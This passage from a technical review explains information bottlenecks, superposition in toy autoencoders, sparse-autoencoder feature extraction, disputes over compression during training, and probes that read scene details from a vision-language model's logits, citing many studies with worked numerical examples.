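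Adding noise or rounding the values makes the penalty finite and useful, but the result then depends on the noise or the rounding. If a unit's output follows a Gaussian distribution with variance S and the noise is Gaussian with variance N, the unit transmits

½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits. With S = 1 and N = 0.01, that is 3.3 bits. With N = 0.0001, it is 6.6 bits, although the network before the noise is exactly the same. Multiplying the unit's output by ten has the same effect as the smaller noise, which is why Amjad and Geiger insist that the noise or rounding must adapt to the scale of the representation. Without that, a network could reduce its penalty just by shrinking its outputs. How many bits a layer keeps is therefore partly a matter of how finely someone chooses to measure it.

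Noise also gives orderly codes an advantage over scrambled ones that would otherwise score equally well. Small disturbances do little harm when inputs of the same class lie close together and far from other classes, but a great deal when the classes interleave. Amjad and Geiger therefore credit the success of methods like the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues at least partly to the noise and to the approximations in the training objective, rather than to the information bottleneck principle. The modified methods favour compact, well-separated clusters, which are easier for the next layer to use but may still not correspond to anything people have a name for.

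### Counting only usable information

Mutual information takes no account of how hard a message is to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decipher them, but they are useless to an ordinary reader. Xu and colleagues define a measure that depends on a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

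I_V(T→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach from T)

The log loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure equals mutual information. If V is smaller, the measure can be lower, and computation can raise it, so the data processing inequality does not hold for this measure. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information but makes the message far more usable.

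In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) build a bottleneck on this measure. Some predictor in V must be able to find the label from the representation, but none may be able to tell apart inputs with the same label. During training, they use one predictor that learns the real labels and several others that try to learn labels assigned at random within each class, and they adjust the encoder to help the first and hinder the others. For deterministic labels, they prove that if a representation meets both requirements perfectly, any predictor in V that fits the training data as well as possible will also do as well as possible on new data.

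Experiments by Dubois and colleagues support the idea. They searched for a predictor that fitted the training images well but did as badly as possible on test images. With an unrestricted representation, they found one with a log loss of 10.23 on the test images. The variational bottleneck reduced this worst case to 1.82, and the decodable bottleneck to 1.41. The choice of V also mattered. When they designed a representation for a wide network and gave it to a narrow one, the narrow network often couldn't separate the classes.

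The decodable bottleneck can therefore reject a code that is too scrambled for its family of predictors, V. It still doesn't require the code to keep the reasons, because it aims to make all inputs with the same label indistinguishable to V. A copy of the label meets that aim perfectly, as long as the predictors in V can decode it. The method also allows some scrambling. If V contains all linear classifiers, reversibly mixing four properties into four weighted sums leaves the score unchanged, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing with different weights. V is a family of mathematical functions, and Dubois and colleagues, who designed the method to improve predictions on new data, don't claim that people can understand the result.

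Usable information also does not show what a particular model uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have one bit of usable information relative to the same family of predictors, although one never makes an error and the other is wrong half the time. The measure describes the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one in use.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also makes information depend on the observer. It separates the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn from whatever looks random to that observer. Output from a good pseudorandom generator counts as noise, even though a short program produced it. The paper's measure of structure could distinguish a data set with learnable patterns from an equally large one without them, but it doesn't show whether those patterns are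 relevant to a given task.

### Relevance without causes

In 1971, long before the information bottleneck, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon proposed that explaining an event means finding the factors that change its probability. These factors divide cases into a set of groups, which he called the statistical relevance basis. All cases in a group have the same chance of the outcome, and no further relevant factor divides them. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, point out that when β grows without limit, the bottleneck produces the same groups.

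Shalizi and Crutchfield also identify these groups with the "causal states" of their own earlier theory. Despite the name, the definition of causal states in this case uses only probabilities. They consider the bottleneck well suited to practical compression, where losing some predictive information is acceptable. They prefer causal states, which keep all the predictive information, for representing the causal structure of a natural process.

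Probabilities alone do not identify causes, however. Suppose a storm follows 80% of low barometer readings and 10% of high ones. If the reading is the only input, the best code divides cases into low and high, which is highly relevant to whether a storm is coming. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, because falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Mutual information is also symmetric, so a disease and its symptoms are equally informative about each other, though only the disease causes the symptoms. Salmon later concluded that statistical relevance isn't enough and that an explanation must also describe causes.

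In a bottleneck model, T causes the prediction, but the groups leave out how each input came to belong to its group. The destroying angel and the deadly webcap are both poisonous mushrooms, but their toxins differ, with the destroying angel's mainly destroying the liver and the webcap's the kidneys. If the target is whether a mushroom is edible, the ideal code puts both in the same group. The code word for that group means "deadly", which is the prediction that someone asking for an explanation already had.

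Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) address part of the problem in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*. They call the ordinary method purely statistical and replace information about the target with causal control over it, which is how much the target would change if someone changed the input. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes this as a version of sufficiency that applies to interventions. A causal code would discard the barometer reading, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather. It would still not need to separate the two mushrooms, because eating either one can kill.

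## Narrow layers: dropping weak features or storing them on top of one another

Most networks with a narrow layer restrict it only by giving it few units, without adding noise or penalising the number of bits it carries. Even a single noiseless unit can in principle hold unlimited information, so what such a layer loses depends largely on what the rest of the network can recover from it. The simplest case is the autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Because the target is the input, everything in the input counts as relevant, but the layer still has to discard some of it.

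### The directions that vary most

A linear autoencoder computes only weighted sums, and training minimises the squared error of its reconstruction. Suppose the input consists of three independent measurements with variances of 4, 2 and 1, and the narrow layer has two units. Dropping a measurement and guessing its average adds its variance to the error, so the best layer keeps the first two and has an error of 1.

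When measurements are correlated, the best layer keeps weighted sums of them. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most when the weights have a fixed overall length, and each later component varies most among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) traces this description of the optimum to papers by Bourlard and Kamp in 1988 and Baldi and Hornik in 1989.

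A linear autoencoder therefore drops weak features, where "weak" means only that they vary little. The Gaussian bottleneck of Chechik and colleagues ignores a measurement unrelated to the target, however much it varies, whereas a linear autoencoder keeps that measurement first if it varies most. In the savannah photographs, nightfall changes nearly every pixel and a distant lion changes a few dozen, so a layer with few units would probably keep the light level but not the lion.

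Individual units also need not match individual components. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, explain that ordinary training finds the space spanned by the top components but not the components themselves, because the decoder can undo any reversible mixing of the units. If the components were brightness and contrast, one unit might hold their sum and the other their difference. They prove that a penalty on the squared weights removes this ambiguity, so that an analyst can calculate the components from the decoder's weights. Training can also miss the optimum. *A prism hierarchy* finds that, in autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share weights, large starting weights can trap a very narrow layer in directions along which the data never vary.

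### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, added one simple non-linear step to a linear autoencoder and got very different behaviour. Their model is

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The encoder computes T = Wx, which has fewer units than x has features. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which feature i moves T. The decoder reuses the same weights, adds a bias to each output, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

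The inputs are artificial, so the true features are known. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the total over all inputs of

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors about feature i cost.

Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of differing importance and only two units. On dense inputs, where features are almost always present, it stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as a linear autoencoder would. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions,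 by giving them overlapping directions, is called superposition.

Superposition never pays in the linear version, whose loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

with the second sum running over all pairs of different features. Giving a feature a direction of full length reduces the first sum. The second sum measures interference. If two directions are not perpendicular, the presence of one feature changes the output for the other. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and the interference from a third cancels whatever the model gains by including it.

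ReLU makes some of this interference harmless. If feature i is the only one present and has the value 1, the interference becomes

Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

When two features point in opposite directions, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is −1, and ReLU turns the unwanted signal into zero. In a regular pentagon, a feature sends a signal of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features on the far side. ReLU removes the negative signals, and a negative bias can reduce the positive ones. The trained models used a slight negative bias and lengthened their feature directions to offset the bias's effect on the true signal.

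### Why rare features can share

ReLU cannot remove the interference between features that share a line when they occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent on-off features share one unit, T = x₁ − x₂. A positive T means the first is present, and a negative T means the second is. If both are present, they cancel, and the decoder treats both as absent. The alternative is to give the unit to one feature and always decode the other as absent.

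| How often each feature occurs | Error when one feature has the unit | Error when both share it | Variance of each feature recovered when shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 75% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 99% |

When features each occur with probability p, leaving one out gives an expected error of p, while storing two on top of each other gives 2p², because mistakes happen only when both occur at once. As features become rarer, these coincidences become rarer much faster, so sparse features can be stored together with little error. This advantage depends on a non-linear decoder. The best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so a poor score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is missing.

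Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one unit. They fixed the first feature's importance and varied the second's from a tenth of that value to ten times it. The models ignored the second feature, stored both features in the unit, or stored only the second, depending on its relative importance and on how sparse both features were. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

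Superposition complicates the claim that a narrow layer discards features. The toy model does drop whole features on dense inputs, but on sparse inputs it may keep them all and lose only the ability to tell some unusual combinations apart. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features at 120° to one another in a plane. The decoder recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone, but when all three occur with equal strength they add up to zero, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one.

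Sparse inputs also contain less information. Listing which of 1,000 on-off features are present takes 1,000 bits if all combinations are equally likely, but only about 43 bits if exactly five are present each time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that when few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store and recover through weighted sums can grow exponentially with its width. The width needed depends mainly on how many features are active together. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear decoder that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of T needs a width roughly proportional to k.

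None of this makes the layer easier to read. In the pentagon, a single unit responds to several unrelated features. Features that people would keep apart can also merge. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two units on three pairs of features. The two features in a pair always appeared together, but their strengths varied separately. When each pair appeared in fewer than about 5% of inputs, the models stored all six features. As the pairs became more common, the features within one pair after another merged, until at about 25% the models stored only the sum of each pair and lost the difference between its members. If fur and ears always appeared together in photographs, a layer might likewise store "fur plus ears" and nothing that separates them. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

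### A feature that disappears from the output

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a similar autoencoder to test whether a feature that disappears from the output is also gone from the representation. Their inputs had 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the narrow layer had four units. In 100 networks, they placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on one line. They kept the encoder fixed from the start, trained the decoder to reconstruct the inputs, and then trained it to keep the output for B close to zero as well.

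They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without it. The suppressed networks averaged 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they appeared to have lost B. Restoring only the bias on the output for B to its earlier value raised the average to 0.815. The decoder had still been computing a score that rose with B, but the new bias had pushed the score below zero, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.

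The recovery was partial. The restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B at a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1% of inputs without B. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden score with its absolute value. This produced large outputs but an AUROC of only 0.159, because the network now responded more strongly to A than to B. An output becoming active again is therefore not enough to show that a feature has been recovered.

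Freezing the encoder guarantees that B stays in T, as Samanta and colleagues point out, so these runs show only that the absence of B from the output is poor evidence that the layer before it has lost B. In 30 further networks, they let the encoder train too while they suppressed B. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501. The AUROC of a linear probe on the four units fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Both results suggested that the layer had discarded B, but a more flexible probe, built from many small decision trees, still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression.

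Such a faint trace can survive because the layer has no noise. An empty input produces exactly zero in all four units, while an input containing only B produces a tiny non-zero value. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the layer's original typical activity, the flexible probe's score dropped to 0.502. Whether the layer had discarded B therefore depended on which probe was used and how precisely it could read the layer's activity.

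Further runs showed why B faded. Starting again from the networks with frozen encoders, Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on the other 15 outputs alone, with no penalty on the output for B. B's direction still shrank, to 0.0025, but it did not shrink at all when they removed B from the training inputs. B was a nuisance for the other 15 features because it was independent of them and its signal could only disturb their reconstruction. Ordinary training removed nearly all of that signal without any explicit penalty on information.

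These are small networks with known features, and the details depend on their design. With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, the suppressed output was tiny but still ranked inputs almost as well as before. Opposed pairs can also form when networks learn their own directions. Among 1,200 such networks, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs where the two features occurred independently and 48% of runs where the researchers prevented them from occurring together.

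### Evidence from language models

Superposition is much harder to establish in a large network because nobody has a list of the network's true features. The usual sign is a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated properties. Barez and colleagues report that such neurons are widespread but still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues explain that polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If a layer stores two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the layer's two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron when the layer has enough room to store them separately.

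Directions are easier to count in the output layer of a language model, which assigns one to each token (a word or piece of a word). Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a model has more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), they found that the average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/width. In their version of the toy model, errors caused by interference fall at the same rate across a wide range of conditions. The part of the language models' loss that depends on size fell at nearly that rate, in proportion to 1/width^0.91.

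This is good evidence of crowding in the output layer, with tokens as the features. As Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't cover the intermediate layers, where one would look for a feature such as "has a mane". Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/width, so the average doesn't show how the tokens are arranged. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that some overlaps reflect real relations in meaning. If so, forcing the directions apart could distort the concepts.

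The amount of superposition also depends on how a network is trained. In their toy model, Liu and colleagues changed only weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. With strong weight decay, the model kept little more than the most frequent features. With weak or negative weight decay, it kept nearly all the features but stored them with overlaps. Layers of the same width can therefore either drop features or overlap them, even when trained on the same data.

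### Many units, few of them active

To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the values of T. Its middle layer is usually much wider than T, and the restriction is on how many units are active at once. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc T + b)

T' = Σ zᵢ dᵢ

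loss = ‖T − T'‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Each unit zᵢ has a direction dᵢ, and the network rebuilds T by adding up the directions of the active units, each scaled by zᵢ. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the loss penalises activity. Suppose T contains a single feature of strength a, and one unit has a direction of length 1 that matches it. The loss is lowest when that unit has the value a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore drops the weakest features and slightly shrinks the rest. Other versions replace the penalty with a fixed number of units that can be active.

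The method can recover features from toy models well enough to estimate how many there are. Bereska and colleagues calculate each unit's share of the total activity, take the entropy of those shares, and convert that into an effective number of features. In toy models, their measure of superposition correlated at 0.94 with the known answer. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, effective features per neuron peaked in the early layers and then declined. Networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, probably because their inputs were not sparse, which fits the toy model.

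Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on much larger models. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes. According to the paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* and the growing problem of polysemantic neurons prompted the effort to decode superposition with sparse autoencoders.

The units of a sparse autoencoder only estimate the network's features, and the penalty can distort these estimates. For example, if a layer stores "dog" and "poodle" in perpendicular directions, a photograph of a poodle might activate both with a strength of 1. Two units that match these features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing midway between the two directions rebuilds the same T with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce a poodle unit that includes the dog signal and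 a dog unit that responds to every dog except poodles, an effect called absorption. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate the dog unit would think it detects all dogs.

A wide autoencoder can also split a feature, using separate units for poodles, terriers and hounds instead of one for dogs. Shi and colleagues observe that an autoencoder can do this and still score well on the usual evaluations, so the number of units is not a count of the network's features. They also cite a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

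### Asking people to find the features

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested whether people can recognise these features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six image models. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a classifier built on that layer, so the test was not limited to the clearest features.

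In each trial, a participant saw a synthetic image that strongly activated a feature, and real photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature appeared. The participant then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. The score ranks activation at that spot against the rest of the photograph, with average activation scoring 50%, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of clicks were correct.

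The table shows results from 228 participants. The last two columns show how often each model agreed with people about which of three images was the odd one out. Guessing gives 33%. The fine comparisons test subtle visual similarity, and the coarse ones test broad similarity of meaning.

| Model | Training | Location score | Fine agreement | Coarse agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
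| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80.0 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

People did much better than chance on every model, so they could recognise many of these features well enough to find them in a new picture. Some models' features were easier to recognise than others', although all six sets came from the same kind of bottleneck. Colin and colleagues conclude that models trained on labels have more interpretable features, but ViT-S was barely ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP. Location scores correlated with coarse agreement (0.84), but not significantly with fine agreement or classification accuracy. With only six models, the link to coarse agreement is suggestive at best.

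A companion paper, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's fine similarity judgments. Among 119 participants, the median location score was 71.2 for the original model and 86.8 for the adjusted one. Fine agreement rose from 86.8% to 95.5%, well beyond the range of the six models in the table. That range was narrow, which may be why fine agreement predicted nothing among those models. The adjusted model was less accurate, classifying 77% of test images correctly compared with 84% for the original.

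Its features had also become more compact and visually simpler. Compact features may be easier to click on correctly even if they mean no more to the person clicking, so part of the improvement could come from the form of the test. A person can also click on the right patch of a turtle's shell without knowing whether the feature stands for the shell, its texture or turtles in general.

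## Whether trained networks discard what the task does not need

Most layers of a neural network have plenty of units, no added noise and no penalty on the bits they carry, so they aren't bottlenecks by design. Naftali Tishby, who co-invented the information bottleneck, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed that ordinary training nevertheless makes these layers discard what the task doesn't need. If so, a trained classifier would become a bottleneck on its own, and its later layers would be a natural place to look for the features that matter.

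### Fitting and then compressing

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on an artificial task. Each input was a pattern of 12 on-off values, so there were 4,096 possible inputs and identifying one took 12 bits. A rule labelled about half the patterns 1 and the rest 0, and a pattern gave 0.99 bits of information about its label. The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Nearly all the units used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped response curve that keeps outputs between −1 and 1.

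To measure how much information a layer carried, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each output fell into. Two inputs counted as indistinguishable if every unit in the layer gave outputs in the same bin for both. They then plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y) for each layer as training went on, in a diagram known as the information plane. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights, each trained on 85% of the patterns.

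During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand passes, their information about the input, I(X;T), fell substantially, while their information about the label mostly continued to rise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that training has a short fitting phase and a much longer compression phase. They believed compression was largely responsible for deep networks' ability to handle new examples.

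They attributed it to randomness in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Early on, the batches mostly pushed the weights in the same direction, but after about 350 passes the average push was smaller than the variation between batches. From then on, they argued, the weights wandered almost at random among settings that kept the error low, which erased details of the input that didn't affect the error.

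When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that their 50 networks ended up at nearly the same points in the information plane with different weights, and they warned that trying to interpret single units in such networks can be meaningless.

### A drop that depends on the response curve

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on the MNIST digits, where they estimated information with a different method.

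A model with a single hidden unit explains why. The input X follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the unit multiplies it by a weight w, and T is the bin in which the output falls:

T = bin(tanh(wX))

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that land in bin i. At w = 0.1 the outputs cluster near zero and T carries 2.6 bits. At w = 1 they spread across all 30 bins and T carries 4.9 bits. At w = 10 most outputs are close to −1 or 1, and T carries 2.0 bits. As w grows further, the information approaches 1 bit, because T shows little more than the input's sign.

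Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. But the unit's exact output determines the input at each of these weights, so the loss comes from the bins, which are not part of the network. For a ReLU unit with bins of a fixed width, the measured information keeps rising, by about half a bit each time a large weight doubles.

Saxe and colleagues tested the explanation based on randomness. They trained networks on the whole data set at every step, which removes the variation between batches, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. The shift from consistent to conflicting batches also occurred in networks that did not compress. They also object to the theory behind the explanation, because random wandering produces a spread of possible weights across training runs, whereas I(X;T) concerns the spread of inputs to one network with fixed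 weights.

Compression was also not reliably linked to generalisation, meaning performance on new examples. ReLU networks generalised well without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted, doing worse on new examples than on their training data. In networks that computed only weighted sums, two cases followed similar paths along the input axis of the information plane but had very different test errors.

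One experiment did support the intuition that networks discard nuisances. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 relevant to the target and 70 irrelevant. They calculated the information in the hidden layer exactly, after assuming it had a fixed amount of noise. Total information about the input, I(X;T), showed no compression phase, even though information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Information about the relevant inputs increased. The network therefore discarded nuisance information as it learned the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. A fall in I(X;T) is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to discard a particular nuisance.

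### Clusters in place of lost bits

Exact information in a network without noise is usually infinite or constant, so it cannot fall gradually. To find out what the binned measurements had been tracking, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. This made I(X;T) finite and a property of the network itself. Small amounts of noise barely changed the networks. On MNIST, a network without noise made about 50 validation errors and one with a noise level of 0.1 made 51, but one with a level of 0.5 made 2,200.

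Their smallest example has one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The unit must separate 3 from the others. Its weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart until the noise no longer hides the differences between them, and the unit then carries about 2 bits. Further growth pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together at the lower end of the tanh curve. Once the noise makes those three indistinguishable, only 0.81 bits remain.

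In a noisy version of the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used, the mutual information between input and representation, I(X;T), rose as the representations of different inputs moved apart and fell as inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint on its weights that kept most units away from the ends of the tanh curve. The clusters did not form and the compression disappeared, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network. The unconstrained network's test loss also began to rise late in training, while two of its layers were still compressing, but the constrained network's did not.

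Clustering can also happen where binning shows no compression. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each unit's output into just two bins. Almost all of 10,000 images still produced their own combination of bins, so each layer appeared to hold about 13.3 bits throughout training. But after one pass through the training data, images of the same digit were closer together in the last two layers than images of different digits.

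This changes what the 2017 result means for explaining a network. A layer that groups photographs of zebras together and separates them from photographs of horses makes the animals easy to tell apart. But the small differences within the zebra cluster may still encode the light, the grass and the angle of each photograph. A later layer or a probe could amplify those differences.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews 20 studies of this kind. Five found no compression and nine had mixed results. The studies used different networks, response curves and estimators, and Geiger argues that their information planes can't be compared directly. Geiger concludes that most of the reported compression is consistent with shrinking or clustering, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation is more convincing than the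 evidence for one. A network can apparently classify well without a minimal representation. Geiger also places these analyses among tools that help machine-learning experts understand training, rather than tools that explain decisions to users.

### Expansion and compression in a language model

These experiments used small classifiers. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in OLMo2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Binning every unit of such a model would take too much memory, so the researchers used an estimator that compares directions.

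The model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token at each layer. Conklin and colleagues treat this list as an arrow, scale it to length 1, and measure the cosine of its angle to each of 100 randomly chosen reference directions w₁ to w₁₀₀. They convert the cosines into shares that add up to 1:

aᵢ(t) = exp(cos(t, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(t, wⱼ)/ε)

The setting ε controls how strongly the nearest directions dominate. Averaging the shares over all tokens gives a distribution whose entropy is H(T). Averaging only over occurrences of one token x gives H(T|x), and the estimate of mutual information is

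I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|x)

Suppose there were only two reference directions and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "of". If "cat" gives average shares of 90% and 10%, and "of" gives the reverse, the estimate is 0.53 bits. With 70% and 30% in place of 90% and 10%, the estimate falls to 0.12 bits. Conklin and colleagues divide each layer's estimate by the largest possible entropy, log 100, and average over the layers.

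They also had to simplify the input X and the target Y. A language model's input is all the preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so nobody can estimate an average for each. The main analysis therefore uses only the current token as X and only the next token as Y. Other versions use sequences of two, three or four tokens for both X and Y.

For 10,000 samples of web text, information about both the current token and the next token rose early in training. Then, for most of training, information about the current token slowly declined while information about the next token held steady. The change came roughly when the model's prediction error began to level off. A version with 32 billion parameters followed a similar path. A version with 1 billion parameters completed the early rise but then fluctuated and drifted away from the reference line that Conklin and colleagues use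 to judge compression.

That line is I(X;T) = I(T;Y), where every bit about the input is also a bit about the target. Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as approaching optimal compression because these models move towards the line. They acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the true information bottleneck bound, since the best code may need more bits about the input than it provides about the target. In the example of shape and colour, the smallest sufficient code carried 1 bit about the input and 0.53 bits about the target, so it falls short of the line even though no smaller code is sufficient. Conklin and colleagues tried to compute the true bound, but the calculation stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens.

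The finding that the models move closer to the bound still holds, because the true bound lies between the models and the line. But because the line is loose, the remaining gap doesn't measure how much unnecessary information a model carries.

The choice of labels matters more, because a decline in I(X;T) here means that the current token does less to determine the direction of the representation. This could happen because the model discarded information about the token or because the representation took in more of the surrounding text. Conklin and colleagues found that larger models devote a smaller share of their representations to the current token and a larger share to its context. The token-level decline therefore doesn't establish that the model holds less information about its whole input. The declines they found with three- and four-token labels are better evidence of that, though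 the four-token estimates are noisy and the input could be up to 512 tokens long.

### Reading an image from the words a model did not choose

In *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) put questions to trained models that accept both images and text. They asked for a one-word answer and tested what other information they could read from the models' processing before the answer. Each question had the form "Is there a yellow sphere in the image?" and was about an artificial scene containing three to ten objects.

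A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while the hidden states, the values that pass from layer to layer, can carry far more. Between the hidden states and the answer are the logits, one score for every token the model could produce next. The top two are essentially the scores for "yes" and "no". Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states and on increasingly large sets of logits. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions where the correct answer was yes, averaged so that each colour or size counts equally.

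| Property of the object in the question | Chance | Hidden states, best layer | Top 2 logits | Roughly the top 35 | Roughly the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Size | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The top two logits are close to an ideal bottleneck. They carry almost no information about colour but some about how much blur or noise the researchers had added to the image, which is relevant because heavy distortion made the models switch from "yes" to "no". From about 35 logits, the probe read the colour almost as well as from the hidden states.

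The colour result is less surprising than it looks, because the question often names the colour. A probe that recovers "yellow" may have detected it from the question's wording rather than the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated properties mentioned in the question from those that weren't. Probes given about half as many logits as the model has layers could already recover both kinds well, though they did better on the mentioned ones.

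Information about the rest of the scene also survived, though less completely. A baseline guess at the number of other objects was wrong by 2.0 on average. The probe's error was 0.6 from the hidden states, 1.5 from the top 35 or so logits, and 0.84 from the top 500. The models also answered questions about ordinary photographs, where the question concerned something other than a person. A probe detected whether a person was present with an accuracy of 0.94 from the hidden states, 0.50 (chance) from the top two logits, and 0.92 from a set of several hundred logits.

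Fedzechkina and colleagues report, however, that the irrelevant properties did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". The model discards these properties only when it chooses its answer. This has practical consequences because some companies let users see the 20 highest logits. In a simulation where only those logits were available, probes still reached 0.48 on colour for Qwen3-VL-8B.

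### What one layer loses

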